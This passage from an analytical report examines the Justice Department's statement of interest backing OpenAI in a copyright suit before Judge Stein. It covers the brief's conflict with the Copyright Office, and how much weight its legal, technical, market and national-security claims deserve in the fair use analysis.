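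Section 517 does not require the Attorney General to consult anyone, so a lack of consultation would not make the filing improper, but it would weaken the claim that the brief reflects the whole government's expertise. Fischer writes that statements of interest are supposed to give the official position of the entire US government, and that both offices have a legal duty to give impartial input on copyright.

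In mid-November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine was circulating the House Democrats' letter to Attorney General Todd Blanche, with six other signatories and no Republicans. The letter says the lack of consultation and the department's unusual involvement raise "serious questions about potential bias". It requests, by the end of November, every draft of the filing and the names of outside companies and organizations that supplied legal analysis or other material.

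The questions are reasonable, but they are not evidence that a company influenced the brief. The members could not force an answer in November, but Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and could then issue subpoenas. Stein may rule before they obtain any documents.

### The disagreement with the Copyright Office

The Copyright Office released its report on May 9, 2025, and Trump moved to fire Register of Copyrights Shira Perlmutter within days. Perlmutter sued. The D.C. Circuit let her keep leading the office while the suit continues, and the Supreme Court left that order in place on June 30, 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Loses Bid To Remove Copyright Office Leader For Now*. Mount (2026) reported in *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* that the justices acted after ruling in two other cases about presidential firings.

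One of those cases temporarily protected Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. In the latest reported step, around the beginning of October, the administration told the D.C. Circuit that the *Cook* decision does not entitle Perlmutter to stay, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The department's footnote told Stein that Perlmutter was "currently challenging her removal" but did not mention that she was still running the office under a court order that the Supreme Court had declined to lift.

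The removal fight gives the administration a reason to play down the report, and a judge might take that into account. The fight does not affect whether the report's reasoning is sound.

The disagreement could matter to Stein because the Copyright Office has a better claim to expertise. Its lawyers work on copyright every day, and it studied AI training after collecting public comments, while the department wrote for one lawsuit. If a judge gives the government's views extra respect because of its experience, that respect is harder to justify when the most experienced part of the government disagrees. The Office's report is weaker, though, for having been released only as a prepublication version.

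The disagreement over dilution might also make no difference. The Justice Department represents the United States in court, and the Copyright Office cannot veto its briefs. Neither body's reading binds Stein, so he does not need to decide which of them speaks for the government. He can compare their arguments as he would those in two law professors' articles. Both bodies also agree that training can be transformative, which helps OpenAI. Their disagreement about dilution makes them somewhat more credible on this shared point, though the Office qualified its view much more than the department did.

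Plaintiffs in other cases have already tried to use the report. Three days after its release, authors suing Meta sent Judge Chhabria a copy with *Plaintiffs' Statement of Supplemental Authority* (2025), which quoted a 2017 Ninth Circuit opinion under which the Copyright Office is entitled to "at least *Skidmore* deference". Chhabria later endorsed market dilution in *Kadrey*. The department told Stein that Chhabria had done so "[w]ithout the benefit of briefing". The parties had indeed barely argued the theory, but Chhabria had received the government's most detailed discussion of it about six weeks before he ruled.

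Former Senator Rick Santorum and former Representative Rick Boucher joined a brief for OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Hendrix. As former members, they cannot speak for Congress, which wrote the fair use statute and has not amended it to deal with AI.

### Weighing the filing claim by claim

It is misleading to ask how much weight the whole brief deserves, because the department makes several kinds of claims in it.

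| Kind of claim | Example from the filing | Weight it can claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading of the Copyright Act** | Outputs that copy nothing protected cannot cause the kind of market harm that counts | As much as the argument earns |
| **Description of the technology** | Training teaches a model statistical patterns in text | None beyond the evidence in the case |
| **Prediction about markets** | Only the largest companies might be able to pay license fees | Some in principle, but little without data |
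| **Judgment about national security** | Rules that hold back American AI help foreign adversaries | Considerable on security, little on fair use |

#### The Copyright Act

Most of the brief is legal argument, and under *Altmann* the department's reading of a statute gets no special deference. The department itself relied on a similar principle, that judges must find the best reading of a statute for themselves, when it cited *Loper Bright* to argue that Perlmutter's understanding "does not warrant deference". That principle applies equally to the department's reading. The department did not ask for deference, so its position is consistent, but *Loper Bright* gives it no advantage over the Copyright Office. Under *Skidmore*, the Office's reading would probably get more weight than the department's.

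The remaining question is how good the department's argument is. Its claim about substitution has support in *Authors Guild v. Google*, which binds Stein. Its strict separation of training from outputs is easier to challenge, and even Lee does not fully accept it. He told the Senate that a model that routinely produces infringing outputs might not qualify for fair use "even in the training", because its developer had not installed good enough guardrails. On that view, Stein would have to examine what ChatGPT produces before he could rule on training.

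#### How training works

The department took its basic account of training from Stein's own opinion, so he will learn little from it. Some of the description is also argument. By saying that a model uses articles to learn patterns and not to duplicate their expression, the department takes a side on whether a model absorbs something of value from the way an author writes. Sag devotes part of the neutral amicus brief to rejecting the idea that it does, which suggests that the question is still disputed. Stein will have to rely on the experts' evidence, not the department's summary.

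The same goes for the claim that few outputs reproduce protected text, which depends on OpenAI's evidence.

#### Markets and competition

The department has experience with competition through its Antitrust Division, so a careful forecast of how license fees would affect AI developers could deserve attention. The department instead wrote, without citing figures, that only the largest companies "might" have enough capital, and no career antitrust attorneys signed the brief. Masnick considers this competition argument the most important in the filing, because he thinks a ruling against fair use would entrench the biggest developers and wipe out smaller ones, including those that release open models. That prediction is plausible, but it depends on how much licenses would cost and who would have to buy them.

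In October, Stein struck a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI said the study's author had failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denied any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion, as Albanese reported. A party's expert has to disclose methods and funding and answer the other side's questions. The department does not have to do any of this for its predictions, which is a good reason to give them less weight than expert evidence.

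Even an accurate prediction might not help OpenAI much, because factor four is about the market for the copyrighted work, not the market for language models. Competition among AI developers could count as a public benefit, but Stein would still have to weigh it against the authors' and publishers' losses.

#### National security

Courts defer most to the executive branch on security and foreign affairs, where it has information that judges lack. If the department said that losing ground in AI would harm the military, Stein would have little basis for disagreeing. The department would have more difficulty connecting that harm to fair use.

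National security is not one of the four fair use factors. The list is not exhaustive, so Stein could consider national security separately, but the department put its security claims under factor four, as public benefits of training. It relied on *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court asked whether the benefits were related to copyright's concern with creative expression, and choosing missile targets is unrelated to that concern. The department tried to connect the two by saying that creative benefits "often overlap" with security interests, because language models can help officials analyze facts reported in Times articles. But copyright does not protect facts, so officials can already analyze them without a fair use ruling.

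The security claims also do not show how much damage licensing would do. If the government itself needs to use copyrighted material, Section 1498 already lets it authorize a contractor's copying, leaving the owner to seek compensation from the United States.

Ross Intelligence made a national security argument before the department did. In March 2026 it told the Third Circuit that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security because the government relies heavily on AI models that need training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). Ross cited court filings from a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Six months later the court ruled against Ross, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves described the appeal as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The comparison is imperfect because Ross made a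 legal search tool and could not speak for the government. Still, the result suggests that judges can acknowledge the importance of AI and then apply the usual fair use factors.

Masnick calls the security argument weak and unnecessary, since the fair use analysis does not depend on it. Stein could disregard the brief's opening pages, which contain almost nothing relevant to the four factors.

### Where the filing could have an effect

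The filing could most directly influence the case through Stein's ruling on summary judgment. If he rejects market dilution, it will be hard to tell whether the department persuaded him, because OpenAI makes much the same argument. An opinion that borrowed the department's comparison with Joan Didion or its warning about remedies would be better evidence of its influence. The brief could also help the plaintiffs if Stein cites its stage-by-stage method when he rules on the pirated books.

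Within days of the filing, Ross sent it to the Third Circuit in a letter under Rule 28(j), which lets a party tell an appeals court about significant new authorities after briefing has ended. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *ROSS Intelligence informs Third Circuit of United States' Statement of Interest* (2026) predicted that other AI companies would do the same. The blog's author had joined a brief supporting Ross. A government brief is not an authority in the way a court decision is, and the judges had heard oral argument almost three months earlier. Ross still lost, and its letter appears to be the only publicly reported use of the filing in another court.

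The department's attack on dilution may matter more in two newer suits by book publishers, against Meta and Google, where Albanese describes dilution as central. Music companies are also suing Anthropic and the AI music generators Suno and Udio, but Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* noted that the department's position covers copyrighted text. Its reasoning therefore fits song lyrics better than recordings. At an October hearing in a suit over lyrics, a California judge seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defense and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. The article does not connect the judge's comments to the department's brief.

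An appeal to the Second Circuit would give the government a second chance to argue, but it may not come quickly. If Stein decides only part of a suit, the losing side will usually need permission to appeal before the rest is finished. The Second Circuit would decide the legal questions afresh, and its rulings would bind every federal trial court in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

To file there as an amicus, the department would need the Solicitor General's approval. The government sometimes files copyright briefs in that court, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Amicus Briefs Archive* lists one in *Atticus v. Dramatic Publishing*. Copyright Office lawyers have often helped shape the Solicitor General's copyright briefs, so the Office might have the say it reportedly lacked in September. A brief that both offices supported would be harder for the plaintiffs to dismiss. If the Solicitor General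 instead dropped the strict separation of training from outputs, or did not file, the plaintiffs could cite that as a reason to discount the September brief.
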